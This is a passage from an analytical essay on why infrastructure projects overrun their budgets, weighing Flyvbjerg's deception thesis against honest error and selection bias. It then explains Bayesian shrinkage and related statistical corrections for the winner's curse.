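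Flyvbjerg's database has since grown to more than 16,000 projects, though outsiders can't freely inspect it. In *The Iron Law of Megaproject Management*, Flyvbjerg (2017) estimates that about one very large project in ten stays on budget, one in ten finishes on time and one in ten delivers its promised benefits. He multiplies these to get the often-repeated figure that one in a thousand does all three. This assumes the three are independent, but he explains in the same chapter that delays cause both cost overruns and benefit shortfalls. The true share is probably higher, though still small.

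### What promoters told interviewers

Overruns alone don't show what promoters intended, so Flyvbjerg also relies on two sets of interviews. The British Department for Transport commissioned the first set, which he and the consultancy COWI conducted. In *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning*, Flyvbjerg (2004) reports what planners, officials and consultants said about local transport schemes. Local authorities bid for money from the national government, which generally paid the whole cost of a major scheme and had never cancelled one for an overrun after approval. A low estimate therefore improved an authority's chances of getting the money and carried very little risk.

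One planner said in an interview that planners often "know the real costs" but find it difficult to tell local politicians, who know that a high figure reduces the chances of funding. Another said, "It's all about passing the test". The report concludes that an authority with a realistic budget for a light rail scheme risked losing out to authorities with unrealistic ones. The government, as funder, was not always a strong check either, since it had pledged about 25 new tram lines by 2010.

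The 2004 report calls its analysis preliminary and is cautious about whether promoters meant to deceive. Most interviewees blamed routine and a lack of demand for careful risk analysis more than intent to cheat. One project manager said that people certainly tried to make their projects look good, then corrected himself and said that it wasn't very deliberate. The 2009 article quotes several of the same British interviews but concludes that they and the American ones "falsify" explanations based on honest error or optimism where political pressure is high. The British interviews don't support a conclusion that strong.

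The American evidence of deception is more direct. In the 1980s, the planning scholar Martin Wachs interviewed people who had worked on transit proposals. Several told him they had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. One planner admitted repeatedly lowering a project's estimated cost and raising its passenger forecast for an elected official who wanted it started. But Flyvbjerg and colleagues note that Wachs studied few projects and described most of his evidence as circumstantial.

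The two studies are good evidence that the incentive exists and that some planners acted on it. They can't show how many did, or how much of the average overrun came from deliberate understatement. People who were willing to talk may also differ from those who weren't.

### The Channel tunnel

Flyvbjerg's main case is the rail tunnel between Britain and France. When its private owner, Eurotunnel, offered shares to the public in 1987, the prospectus described the construction techniques as well proven and suggested that 10% would be a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs. Two hundred banks passed this information on to investors.

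The Channel Tunnel cost 80% more to build than forecast, after adjusting for inflation, and its financing cost 140% more. According to Flyvbjerg, revenue began at a tenth of the forecast and eventually reached half. Even then, revenue per pound of construction cost was only 28% of what investors had been led to expect. He puts the return on investment at minus 14.5%. Ricard Anguera concluded in a 2006 evaluation that the British economy would have been better off without the tunnel.

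*The Economist* pointed out in 1989 that the prospectus had given a best possible outcome, which investors could easily mistake for an average one. The estimate could be met only if nothing went wrong with the geology, technology, contracts or safety rules. The World Bank calls this way of estimating the "EGAP principle", short for "everything goes according to plan". Such an estimate can be accurate about every item it includes and still be far too low, because it leaves out the cost of things going wrong.

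The tunnel clearly went ahead on figures that were much too favourable, but it is weaker evidence for the rest of the account. Flyvbjerg leaves open whether anyone skewed the figures deliberately, and he doesn't identify a better project that lost to the tunnel. Private investors funded the tunnel, whereas his argument is mainly about promoters competing for public funds.

### Do the worst projects win?

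The subtitle of the 2009 article says that "the worst infrastructure gets built". The data support only the weaker claim that the projects built are worse than forecast. The article blurs the two claims by calling the projects with the largest overruns, shortfalls and risks of failure the "unfittest", although a project can overrun badly and still be the best one available.

If the promoters of both rail lines in the earlier example understate their costs by 30%, the northern line appears to cost $700 million and the southern line $840 million. The ministry picks the northern line, which really is cheaper, and the project overruns by 43%. The overrun was the same when the ministry picked the wrong line, so an auditor who saw only the overrun couldn't tell whether the ministry had chosen correctly.

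The overrun doesn't show whether the line was worth building either, because that also depends on the value of its benefits. In the 2021 sample, rail forecasts overstated benefits per dollar by a factor of about 2.1. With an error of that size, a line forecast to return three times its cost would still return 1.4 times its cost. A line forecast to return 1.5 times its cost would return only 0.7 times, so it would not be worth building.

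A worse project can beat a better one only if its costs are understated by more, and by enough to outweigh the real difference between the two. In his 2017 chapter, Flyvbjerg argues that the large standard deviations show that misstatement varies between projects, so people can't assume that the best projects still win. "The truth is, we don't know", he writes. The standard deviations are only rough evidence, since they also reflect honest mistakes and bad luck during construction.

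Differences between types of project are more useful evidence. Road forecasts in the 2021 sample overstated benefits per dollar by a factor of about 1.3, compared with 2.1 for rail. On those averages, a rail line's forecast benefits per dollar would have to be about 1.6 times a road's for the two to deliver the same actual benefits per dollar. A ministry that ranked the two by their unadjusted forecasts would choose rail too often.

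It is harder to establish whether the variation outweighs the real differences, because nobody learns the true cost of the projects that lost. To estimate how much variation that would take, suppose that two projects are equally beneficial but one truly costs 20% more, and that the logarithms of their understatements are independent and normally distributed with the same average.

- With a standard deviation of 0.1, the dearer project has the lower estimate 10% of the time.
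- With a standard deviation of 0.26, which is about how much the rail overruns in the 2002 sample varied, it has the lower estimate 31% of the time.

Mistakes are common in the second case, but the project that is actually cheaper still wins more than two-thirds of the time. More generally, if understatement follows the same pattern for good and bad projects, the cheaper one wins at least half the time, however large the understatements are. Competition would then be a less reliable way to choose projects than it appears, but it wouldn't favour the worst ones.

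Approval would favour worse projects only if their promoters understated costs by more. They may well do so, since a weak project, unlike a strong one, can't win with honest figures. Testing this would require independent estimates for both the winning and the losing projects, made before the funder chose.

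## Telling honest error from deliberate understatement

Flyvbjerg argues that promoters understate costs on purpose, based partly on interviews and partly on the pattern of overruns. If forecasters were making honest mistakes, he argues, their estimates would be too high about as often as too low, and would improve as forecasters learned. In the 2002 sample, most estimates were too low and the overruns did not shrink over time, so he and his colleagues concluded that honest error could not be the cause.

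Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018), in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, repeated the first part of the argument. They had tested whether overestimates were as common as underestimates and rejected that hypothesis with p < 0.001, meaning that a sample this lopsided would turn up less than once in a thousand times if the two were equally likely. But the sample contains only projects that somebody chose to build, so the optimizer's curse could also have made the errors lopsided, and the test can't distinguish it from deliberate understatement.

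The lack of improvement over time is harder to dismiss. The bias from choosing projects won't fade by itself while estimates remain uncertain, but a ministry whose projects kept running 30% over budget could add 30% to its budgets without knowing the cause. Lasting overruns therefore suggest that the people who set budgets had poor records, ignored them, or preferred low figures, and only the last of these involves a motive.

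### Overruns on projects that firms paid for themselves

Quirk and Terasawa (1986), in *Sample selection and cost underestimation bias in pioneer projects*, explained one-sided cost overruns without assuming dishonesty, well before Flyvbjerg's first article. Economists usually blamed defence overruns on contracts that reimbursed whatever the contractor spent. Quirk and Terasawa pointed out that overruns were almost as common and as large on privately financed "pioneer" projects, the first of their kind. They therefore set conflicts of interest aside and considered a firm that estimates its own costs without bias.

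The firm uses its estimates to decide which projects to start and which to abandon. It drops projects that look expensive, including some that look expensive only because of an error, and finishes those that look cheap. Under a technical condition, the firm ends up building "precisely those projects with the best chance of exhibiting cost overruns". Under a stronger condition, the overruns are larger for riskier projects.

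Flyvbjerg's 2002 figures only partly fit this second result. Roads had the smallest average overrun and the smallest spread, as expected. But bridges and tunnels had a lower average overrun than rail, even though their overruns varied far more. Something besides uncertainty must differ between the project types, perhaps the promoters' incentives or how strictly funders choose.

An earlier version of the work, *The Winner's Curse and Cost Estimation Bias in Pioneer Projects* (1984), adds that bottom-up estimates are too low even before anyone chooses between projects. Quirk and Terasawa attribute this to the estimator leaving out the value of information. Honest estimates can therefore be biased from the start, so finding such a bias does not prove deliberate understatement.

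### Eliasson and Fosgerau's model

The most direct reply to Flyvbjerg came from Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*. In their model, each project has a true payoff X and an estimated payoff Y. The payoff can be any measure that influences the decision, such as the ratio of benefits to costs. A project goes ahead if its estimate, together with other influences such as politics, clears a bar c. The estimate doesn't have to settle the matter, as long as a better estimate improves a project's chances. They state four propositions:

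1. Approved projects have estimates that are too favourable on average. In symbols, the average of Y − X is positive among approved projects.
2. Raising the bar increases this bias.
3. If the error is simply added to the true payoff, the bias is largest for the approved projects that are truly worst. A poor project needs a large lucky error to clear the bar, while a good one can pass without luck.
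4. Approved projects are truly better on average than the whole pool, provided that better projects tend to receive better estimates. This advantage grows as the bar rises.

The first proposition depends on how forecasters make their estimates. Eliasson and Fosgerau assume only that the errors average zero over the whole pool, which is not enough to guarantee the result. The corrected estimates in the earlier example of ninety projects also had errors averaging zero, yet choosing the highest of them caused no disappointment. The proposition holds if the errors average zero among projects with the same true value. This condition excludes forecasters who shrink their estimates toward the average of similar projects.

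Persistent overruns among chosen projects show that the estimates were not calibrated. The forecasters may have lied, been optimistic, or honestly reported unbiased figures without shrinking them.

The second proposition also has exceptions. The proof covers projects with a fixed true payoff, but raising the bar changes the mix of projects that clear it. Suppose almost every project is worth 10, a few are worth 100, and each estimate is either 5 too high or 5 too low. With the bar at 12, nearly all the approved projects are worth 10 and have estimates that are 5 too high. Raising the bar to 50 leaves only the projects worth 100, which pass whether their estimates are too high or too low, so the bias disappears.

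The claim that the advantage in the fourth proposition keeps growing fails for a similar reason. Kwa and colleagues proved that if errors have much heavier tails than true values, a very high bar brings the average true value of approved projects back to that of the whole pool. Both claims hold when errors and true values are roughly normal. In that case, a ministry that responds to disappointing projects by requiring higher estimated returns will get better projects, but they will fall further short of their estimates.

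Eliasson and Fosgerau suggest testing the third proposition by checking whether the completed projects with the worst outcomes also had the most inflated estimates. But a positive result would not rule out misrepresentation, since promoters of weak projects also have the most reason to understate costs.

### How large the honest bias could be

To see whether selection alone could produce overruns of a realistic size, Eliasson and Fosgerau ran a simulation based on 461 road and rail projects. These were all the candidates on the shortlist for Sweden's transport investment plan for 2010–2021. The simulation worked as follows:

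1. They treated each project's official cost and benefit as its true cost and benefit.
2. They added random errors to both, scaled so that there was no average bias across the 461 candidates.
3. They picked the 100 projects with the highest estimated ratio of benefits to costs.
4. They compared the estimates of those 100 with their true costs and benefits.

They repeated this 20 times for each size of error. With a standard deviation of 0.3, or roughly 30%, the chosen projects cost about 15% more than estimated, and their benefits were overstated by about the same amount. With a standard deviation of 0.5, both figures rose to around 30%.

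Stricter selection increased the bias. Eliasson and Fosgerau enlarged the pool to 4,610 projects by copying the list, set the error at 0.4 and chose one project in ten. The average cost overrun was almost 40%. The bias also grew when they made the candidates' true costs and benefits more alike. They compare these results with a survey of 21 studies, in which average overruns ranged from zero to 50%.

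Real estimates may have errors of this size, but we can measure them only after projects are completed. In Flyvbjerg's 2002 figures, the overruns of both roads and rail had a standard deviation of about 0.25 on a logarithmic scale. In the main simulation, an error of that size would produce an average overrun of about 12%. The actual averages were 20% for roads and 45% for rail, so by this rough comparison, selection might explain more than half of the road overrun but little more than a quarter of the rail overrun.

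Selection could matter more than this comparison suggests, because completed projects probably vary less than the original candidates did, and funders may choose a smaller share than 100 out of 461. It could also matter less, because real funders don't choose by estimated returns alone. Some studies cited by Eliasson and Fosgerau found that the ratio of benefits to costs had little or no influence on which projects went ahead. Eliasson and Fosgerau reply that cost alone nearly always matters when money is scarce, and that planners drop many ideas before publishing any estimate.

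Even when the errors were large, the projects chosen in the simulation had a much higher true ratio of benefits to costs than a random selection. Such uncertain estimates may therefore still help a funder choose, although Flyvbjerg had argued that analyses built on forecasts this poor would be strongly misleading. But every candidate's errors followed the same pattern in the simulation, so the result may not hold if weak projects have the most inflated figures.

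Eliasson and Fosgerau say they can refute Flyvbjerg's argument but "cannot refute his conclusion", and they accept that there is substantial evidence of deception.

### When costs rise in Sweden

A later working paper, Eliasson's *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (2024), followed the estimates of Swedish projects from early planning to completion. A journal published a revised version in 2025. The working paper used two overlapping datasets, one covering 292 projects that entered the national investment plan from 2010 onwards and the other covering all 276 projects finished between 2004 and 2022.

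Sweden revises its twelve-year plan every four years. A project normally enters at an early planning stage, moves to a late planning stage and then becomes ready for construction. The government must approve each move and can cancel the project instead.

| Period | Average rise in cost | How the changes were distributed |
|---|---|---|
| First entry in the plan to ready for construction | almost 60% | Half of the projects rose by 20% or less |
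| Go-ahead to final cost, projects in the plans from 2010 | 7% | Most changes were close to zero |
| Go-ahead to final cost, projects finished 2004–2022 | 4% | The median rise was 1% |

Eliasson adjusted the figures for construction prices. Those prices rose faster than general inflation, so the increases would be larger if adjusted for general inflation instead.

A minority of projects accounts for most of the rise during planning. Three quarters of projects rose by less than 50%, so the remaining quarter must have risen by roughly 140% or more for the average to reach almost 60%.

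The small overruns after the go-ahead are consistent with both honest error and deliberate understatement. Swedish governments rarely cancel a project once it is in the plan. A revision usually removes fewer than a handful, and often none, so the choice has in effect been made years before the go-ahead. The late estimate has very little effect on which projects are built, so selection can't bias it much, and a promoter has little to gain by lowering it.

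The early estimates are more informative. The most common change in estimated cost during planning was close to zero, which suggests to Eliasson that early estimates reflect a project's most likely cost rather than its average cost. Suppose a type of road costs 100 four times in five, but 300 when the ground turns out to be bad. Its most likely cost is 100 and its average cost is 140. An estimator who always reports 100 will be right about most roads, yet the average overrun will be 40%. This overrun doesn't require anyone to lie, and it would occur even if the government picked its roads at random.

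If every promoter had lowered every estimate, the most common change would have been a clear increase. The Swedish pattern is therefore evidence against universal understatement, though a few promoters may still have understated their costs heavily. It also fits poorly with the simplest version of the optimizer's curse, in which errors are symmetrical and selection shifts the whole distribution.

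Some of the increase came from changes made after the estimate, not from errors in it. Eliasson describes several ways that lock-in, a commitment nobody reconsiders in practice, can raise costs after a project enters the plan. Planners add features because they can see the benefits but not the projects that lose funding as a result. Managers have little reason to look for a cheaper design once their project is safe. Landowners and municipalities can demand extras in return for their cooperation, since they know the government is unlikely to walk away. Project records rarely show how much each change cost, so it is hard to divide the 60% between poor estimates and later additions.

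Eliasson argues that the Swedish Transport Administration gains nothing from low estimates, because its budget depends on total national funding and not on estimates for particular projects. He is affiliated with the agency, so others may want to check this judgement. He accepts that outside promoters have a motive to underestimate, especially early on. The government also sometimes orders the agency to include a project before anyone has assessed it in detail.

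Eliasson thinks the cause of an underestimate matters less than it seems, because the remedy is to reconsider projects as their costs rise, whatever the reason. That may be enough for a government designing a planning system. Someone judging a single estimate still needs to know the cause, because they can ask an honest team to refine its figure, but a team that understated the cost on purpose may well do it again.

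### The dispute between Love and Flyvbjerg

In 2018, Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui described Flyvbjerg's findings as "akin to being fake news". In *Academics clash over causes of transport project cost rises*, Forster (2018) quotes their claim that "no evidence at all" supports delusion and deception as the main explanations. The two attributed overruns largely to complexity and changes in project scope, and wanted to measure overruns from the contract price. Flyvbjerg and thirteen co-authors replied in the 2018 article cited above.

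Flyvbjerg and colleagues again defend measuring from the estimate at the decision to build, and accept the contract price for judging contractors. They concede in a footnote that the real decision often comes earlier than the formal one. This can make a large difference, since most of the increase in the Swedish figures came before the formal go-ahead.

They argue that planners know that projects grow and that ground conditions cause trouble, so if planners leave these things out of an estimate, the root cause of the overrun is the bias that led them to do so. But planners might also leave them out because the rules tell them to price the design as it stands. Showing that an estimate omitted a foreseeable cost doesn't show why the planners omitted it.

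Each side claimed too much. Wachs's interviews with American planners are direct evidence of deception in some cases, so the claim that there is "no evidence at all" is wrong. Flyvbjerg and colleagues were still inferring deception from one-sided errors five years after Eliasson and Fosgerau had refuted that inference.

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui continued the exchange in 2019 with a response co-written with Lavagnon Ika. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2019), in *On De-bunking "Fake News" in the Post-Truth Era*, complained that the critics had left 13 of 14 alleged statistical errors unanswered. Several of these concerned matters such as sample size, so even a full answer would not have shown why costs overrun. Odeck and Welde (2021), in *Cost Overruns of Transportation Infrastructure Projects*, disputed the basic finding that overruns are more common than underruns.

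Andalib and Mills (2026), in *Rethinking the Study of Cost Overruns*, suggest that the two sides are partly describing different periods. In their view, optimism and misrepresentation matter mainly before construction. They cite a study of twelve Norwegian projects with exceptionally large overruns, in which costs rose by about 350% on average before construction and about 45% during it. The first estimate for the Oslo Opera House left out the new road layout that the building required. The roads later became a separate project that cost more than the opera house.

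Andalib and Mills also explain why the many studies of overruns have settled so little. Of the 108 papers they reviewed, 66 relied on questionnaires or interviews that mostly asked people to rate the importance of possible causes. Such ratings show what people in the industry believe about overruns, and respondents may have their own reasons for preferring one explanation.

### Tests for a funder or reviewer

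The best test is to have the same outside team re-estimate both the approved and the rejected projects. Suppose a ministry receives ten proposals and approves the four that look cheapest for what they offer. The table shows two results the team might report about the original cost estimates.

| | Four approved projects | Six rejected projects | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error only | $30 million too low | $20 million too high | right on average |
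| Every estimate also lowered by $20 million | $50 million too low | right on average | $20 million too low |

In the first row, choosing among honest estimates explains the whole shortfall. In the second, it explains $30 million of the $50 million, and something else lowered all the estimates before the ministry chose. The cause could be deliberate understatement, optimism or a mistake that all the estimators shared. It could also be an earlier round of selection, if the promoters had already dropped the ideas that looked expensive. With only ten projects, chance could produce such a difference, so a funder should pool results from several rounds.

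Re-estimating only the winner is much less informative, because the new figure will usually be higher under every explanation. The outsiders should work without seeing the original estimates or knowing which projects won. Afterwards, they can compare the two sets of estimates line by line. If the differences are scattered over many uncertain quantities, honest error is a plausible cause. If the promoter left out a large item that the project obviously needs, such as the roads around the Oslo opera house, the promoter needs to explain the omission.

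Honest error and deliberate understatement can both make overruns grow with competition. When more projects compete for each grant, the winners' estimates tend to be further below the true cost even if every estimator is honest, but promoters also have more reason to lower their figures. A funder can separate the two explanations by looking again at all the proposals, including those that lost. If the estimators are honest, competition doesn't affect the average error across all the proposals. If the average estimate falls further below the outsiders' figures as competition increases, promoters are probably lowering their estimates to win.

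Where projects must meet a fixed pass mark, those that only just passed are worth examining separately, because they should disappoint most if appraisers have been adjusting forecasts to get weak projects through. *Optimism Bias in Multilateral Development Banks' Infrastructure Appraisals* (Parra López, 2026) examined such projects among transport projects financed by three development banks, which typically look for an economic return of at least 12% a year. World Bank road schemes that cleared this mark by up to two percentage points returned about 60% more than forecast, while those that cleared it by more than 24 points returned 2% to 7% less. Honest error would produce this pattern, with returns below forecast at the top of the range and above forecast at the bottom.

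The timing of a cost increase can help a reviewer tell honest error from deliberate understatement if the reviewer also knows what prompted the increase. An increase that follows a ground survey or a detailed design may reflect new information. One that appears soon after approval, with nothing new to explain it, is more suspicious. The reviewer can ask for an updated price of the original design to exclude the cost of later additions.

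It also helps to compare estimates from people who gain from a low figure with estimates from people who don't. About half of the Norwegian cases had strong local promoters, and the beneficiary often understated costs or overstated benefits when another body paid. With development banks, by contrast, the borrowing country promotes the project and the bank appraises it. Across 574 projects, Parra López found no significant difference between the average forecast return and the average return the banks calculated after completion. He infers that the bias found elsewhere comes more from misrepresentation than from optimism, because optimism ought to affect bank staff too.

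That inference is reasonable but uncertain. The banks' projects still cost about 11% more than estimated and finished around two years late. Their returns held up because traffic was higher than forecast. The average forecast return was between 20% and 36%, depending on the bank and type of project, so the pass mark may have excluded few projects and caused little selection bias.

Earlier World Bank projects were less successful under a similar arrangement. In *Project Evaluation and Uncertainty in Practice*, Pohl and Mihaljek (1992) examined 1,015 of them, in transport and other fields, and found that returns averaged 22% at appraisal and 16% when construction ended. Costs in dollars exceeded the estimates by 22%, but this was not evidence of deliberate understatement, because unexpected inflation accounted for the excess. After adjusting for it, the projects cost 6% less than estimated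 on average.

These comparisons cannot distinguish a promoter who lies from one who sincerely believes a figure that is too low, because both submit the same estimate. To tell them apart, a reviewer needs evidence of what the estimators believed at the time, such as earlier drafts with higher totals or an internal budget that differs from the submitted one.

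## Correcting the estimate of the chosen option

A funder who can't tell whether an estimate was made honestly still needs a figure to plan with. The usual remedy is shrinkage, which moves each estimate toward the average value the chooser expected beforehand. It moves noisier estimates further. Smith and Winkler recommended this when they named the curse, and called it "disciplined skepticism".

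### The correction in the normal case

Suppose the true values in a pool of projects are normally distributed around a prior mean, with a standard deviation of τ. Each estimate has an independent normal error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of σ. Then:

corrected value = α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior mean

α = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The derivation takes three steps:

1. Each estimate is a true value plus an unrelated error, so the variance of the estimates is τ² + σ².
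2. The true values contribute τ² of that variance, which is a share α of the total.
3. With normal distributions, the same share applies on average to any one estimate's distance from the prior mean. A project estimated at $10 million above the mean is therefore truly above it by α × $10 million on average.

Suppose the estimates for ten road schemes average $50 million with a standard deviation of $20 million, and each estimate has a standard error of $10 million. The variance of the estimates, in millions squared, is 400, of which 100 comes from error and 300 from real differences, so α is 0.75. A scheme estimated at $80 million has a corrected value of 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 50, or $72.5 million. The same formula raises a scheme estimated at $30 million to $35 million. The remaining uncertainty around each corrected value has a standard deviation of σ√α, or about $8.7 million here.

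### Why the number of options drops out

The formula does not depend on how many schemes there were or whether this one scored highest, even though the bias grows with the number of options. In 1994 the statistician Philip Dawid pointed out a conflict here between classical and Bayesian statistics. Classical methods require an adjustment when someone chooses what to study after seeing the data, but a Bayesian analysis, which combines a prior with the data, gives an option the same corrected value whether someone picked it at random or because it scored highest.

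Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, tested this with a simulation. In each of 1,000 runs he drew ten true values with a standard deviation of 1 and gave each an estimate with a standard error of 2, so α was 0.2. In half the runs he kept one of the ten pairs at random, and in the other half he kept the pair with the highest estimate. He then fitted a line predicting true value from estimate in each group, and the slopes were 0.19 for the random pairs and 0.20 for the winners. Although the winners had much higher estimates, an estimate of a given size predicted about the same true value in both groups.

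The correction grows with the number of options because the highest estimate does. With ten road schemes, the highest estimate averages $80.8 million and the formula removes $7.7 million, which equals the expected disappointment calculated earlier. With a hundred schemes, the highest estimate would average about $100 million, and the same α would remove $12.5 million.

Senn (2013), in *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, explains why the losing options don't affect the corrected estimate of the chosen one. Knowing the prior means knowing how thousands of true values are distributed, as if someone had measured thousands of treatments on enormous samples, so nine more noisy estimates add nothing. He also shows that knowing the prior is a lot to assume. When he drew true values from a normal prior, 100 draws gave a poor picture of its shape and even 1,000 gave only a fair one.

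Shrinkage alone is not enough when the estimates are all of the same thing. If a laboratory takes 200 measurements of one treatment, splits them into ten batches and reports only the best batch, a Bayesian has to account for that selection. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, draw the same distinction for online experiments at Meta. A company needs no adjustment beyond shrinkage if it tests many different product changes and launches the winners, but it does if it tests a single change repeatedly and counts only the successful tests. The formula is therefore not enough for a funder whose applicant reworked one proposal six times and submitted the best version.

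### What a wrong prior does

The correction depends on the prior being right. Suppose ten schemes come from a pool with a mean of $50 million, and that τ and σ are both $10 million. The highest estimate averages $71.8 million, and the scheme behind it is worth $60.9 million on average. The table shows what happens if the chooser knows the pool's mean but misjudges its spread.

| Assumed spread of true values | α used | Average corrected value | Average error |
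|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 0.2 | $54.4 million | $6.5 million too low |
| $10 million (correct) | 0.5 | $60.9 million | none |
| $20 million | 0.8 | $67.4 million | $6.5 million too high |
| No correction | 1 | $71.8 million | $10.9 million too high |

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* argues that people usually assume too wide a spread for the prior, because they widen it to express ignorance. The correction then leaves some of the bias in place. An error in the prior mean also carries into the corrected value, multiplied by 1 − α. This weight on the prior is larger when the estimate is noisier. If the prior mean is $10 million too high, the corrected value is $2.5 million too high when α is 0.75 and $8 million too high when α is 0.2.

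Senn found a subtler problem that arises because drug researchers often test a family of related compounds, and the family as a whole may be better or worse than average. In his example, the prior for any single compound has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the estimates have an error variance of 0.5. The best-looking compound has an estimate of 3, and the others in its family average 1.

With a hundred compounds in the family, the winner's corrected value depends on how alike the compounds are. If they have nothing in common, it is 2, the same as the simple formula gives. If their true values are all equal, it falls to about 1.0, since the winner's lead must be luck. If a fifth of the variance lies between families and the rest within them, it is 2.2, because the other results are evidence that the family is good. All three cases use the same prior for a single compound, so a chooser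 who had thought carefully about only one compound would still not know which corrected value to use.

In a comment on Senn's article, Dawid wrote that sensitivity to the prior can be "enormously inflated" when someone selects what to study after seeing the data. He warned particularly against convenient standard priors. A funder with ten proposals on one topic has to decide whether to compare them with each other, with proposals in general, or with both, and this choice can affect the corrected estimates more than anything in the proposals.

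### When the correction changes the choice

If all the options have the same prior and equally noisy estimates, they get the same α. Shrinkage then pulls the estimates closer together without changing their order, so the chooser picks the same option but expects less from it.

Correcting the estimates can change the ranking of options when some estimates are noisier than others. In titotal's simulation of 30 charitable programmes, half were "grounded" and half were "speculative". The true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives in both groups, but the errors had a standard deviation of 50 lives for grounded programmes and 200 for speculative ones. α is therefore 0.8 for grounded programmes and 0.2 for speculative ones. With a prior mean of zero, a speculative programme needs an estimate four times that of a grounded one to tie with it.

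| | Average estimate of the top programme | Average lives it saves |
|---|---|---|
| 15 grounded programmes | 194 | 155 |
| 15 speculative programmes | 388 | 78 |

The formula implies that, on average, the best-looking speculative programme appears twice as good as the best-looking grounded one but is actually half as good. In the simulation, a speculative programme came first in 93% of runs before correction and about 10% after. When titotal compared the top programme of each kind, the uncorrected estimates ranked the worse one higher about 70% of the time, while the corrected estimates ranked the better one higher about 75% of the time.

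α depends on the ratio of τ to σ, so this isn't a general argument against speculative projects. If the speculative programmes' true effects had also been four times as spread out, their α would have been 0.8 as well, and the correction would have left most of their high estimates intact. A chooser who penalises uncertainty without considering how much the projects' true effects vary will miss the best of them.

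Different prior means can also reorder the options, even when the noise is equal. Suppose one project is estimated at $60 million and comes from a class that averages $40 million, and another is estimated at $55 million and comes from a class that averages $60 million. With an α of 0.5 for both, their corrected values are $50 million and $57.5 million.

The chooser may not know which estimates are noisy. If nobody had labelled titotal's programmes, an estimate of 225 lives would indicate a true effect of about 86, but an estimate of 350 would indicate only about 80, because an estimate that high almost certainly comes from a speculative programme. Denrell and Liu (2012) identified this effect in *Top Performers Are Not the Most Impressive When Extreme Performance Indicates Unreliability*. If reliability varies enough, the option with the highest score can be worse on average than those just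 below it. The chooser therefore benefits from finding out how each estimate was made before comparing them.

### Finding a prior in the data

The options' estimates contain some information about the prior. Their average can serve as the prior mean, and subtracting σ² from their variance gives τ², as in the road example. Statisticians call this approach empirical Bayes. A hierarchical model also treats the prior's mean and spread as uncertain, inferring both from all the estimates together.

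Ten estimates give only a rough idea of the spread of the pool they came from. If their standard deviation is $20 million, the pool's could plausibly be anywhere from about $14 million to $37 million. α could then be anywhere from 0.47 to 0.93, and the corrected value of the scheme estimated at $80 million could be anywhere from $64 million to $78 million. The chooser also needs another source for σ, because the estimates show only the combined spread of true values and errors.

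With hundreds of options, the chooser can drop the assumption that true values are normal. García Rasines, in *Selective Inference*, a set of lecture notes, refers students to Bradley Efron's 2011 paper on Tweedie's formula. If the errors are normal, this formula gives:

corrected value = estimate + σ² × slope of log f

f is the density of all the estimates, and the slope is taken at the estimate being corrected. Suppose σ is $10 million, and around $70 million the density falls by about 5% for each extra $1 million. The slope of log f is then −0.05, so the correction is 100 × −0.05 = −5, which lowers the estimate from $70 million to $65 million. The correction is downward because more schemes have estimates just below $70 million than just above it, so a scheme estimated at $70 million is more likely to have been overestimated than underestimated. If f is normal, the formula reduces to ordinary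 shrinkage. When the estimates have a heavy tail, the density falls only gently at the top, and the correction there is small. The method's weakness is that the chooser most wants to know the slope at the top of the range, where there are the fewest estimates to measure it from.

Geneticists face an extreme version of this problem because they screen huge numbers of genetic variants, most of which have no effect on the disease in question. Xu, Craiu and Sun (*Bayesian Methods to Overcome the Winner's Curse in Genetic Studies*, 2011) note that first reports of a variant's effect are often grossly inflated compared with estimates from later samples. They use a "spike-and-slab" prior, in which a variant's true effect is either exactly zero (the spike) or drawn from a broad distribution (the slab).

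Such a prior shrinks moderate results much more than extreme ones. Suppose 95% of variants do nothing, and the effects of the rest have a standard deviation of three standard errors. A result of 3 standard errors then shrinks to 1.3, because there is about an even chance that the variant does nothing. A result of 5 shrinks only to 4.5. This prior may suit research proposals better than a normal one if most proposals achieve nothing and a few matter a great deal.

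Mudd and colleagues had a similar aim in their work at Meta. Their method sets the prior mean at zero, estimates the typical size of a true effect from a curated set of past experiments, and gives each experiment its own α, which rises with the size of its result. If true effects are typically half as large as a test's standard error, ordinary shrinkage multiplies every result by 0.2. Under their method, a result of 2 standard errors becomes 1.0 instead of 0.4, and a result of 10 becomes 9.6 instead of 2. They proved that the correction approaches zero as results become more extreme. They also found that the method reduced bias more than existing methods did, both in simulations and in data from two of Meta's business units.

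That design suits large online experiments like Bing's, where a huge result is probably real. It would be a poor choice for a funder reading proposals that may contain blunders, because it would barely adjust the most suspect estimates.

### Fresh estimates and corrections without a prior

Someone who distrusts every available prior can commission a new, independent estimate of the chosen option, which, as explained earlier, has no selection bias. But Mudd and colleagues call large-scale replication prohibitively expensive for a company running thousands of tests. Splitting the existing data, using half to choose and half to estimate the chosen option's value, requires no new data, but it raises the standard error of the estimates from each half by about 41%, which makes the choice less reliable.

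Someone with a credible prior should still combine it with both estimates. Suppose the road scheme estimated at $80 million gets a fresh estimate of $66 million, also with a standard error of $10 million. Weighting each figure by the inverse of its variance gives each estimate three times the weight of the prior mean of $50 million, and the weighted average is $69.7 million. If the prior is doubtful, the fresh estimate of $66 million is safer to use.

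*Inference on Winners*, by Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, also corrects the winner's estimate, using only the original estimates and conditioning on the fact that the option won. Suppose two schemes have estimates of $65 million and $60 million, with independent standard errors of $10 million. To win, the first scheme's estimate had to exceed $60 million. The method finds the true value at which an estimate above $60 million would be equally likely to fall above or below $65 million. That value is $54.3 million. If the runner-up's estimate had been $40 million, the corrected value would be $64.9 million, because the first scheme would have needed little luck to win.

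The method gives absurd results in a near tie. With the runner-up at $64 million, the corrected value is about minus $3 million. Andrews and colleagues therefore also propose a hybrid, which keeps the corrected value within a cautious range around the original estimate. Because the method doesn't use a prior, it can't take into account that no road scheme in the pool is likely to be worthless.

### Reference class forecasting

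For public works, the most widely used correction takes its prior from past projects. Reference class forecasting grew out of Kahneman's work with Tversky. Flyvbjerg sets out three steps:

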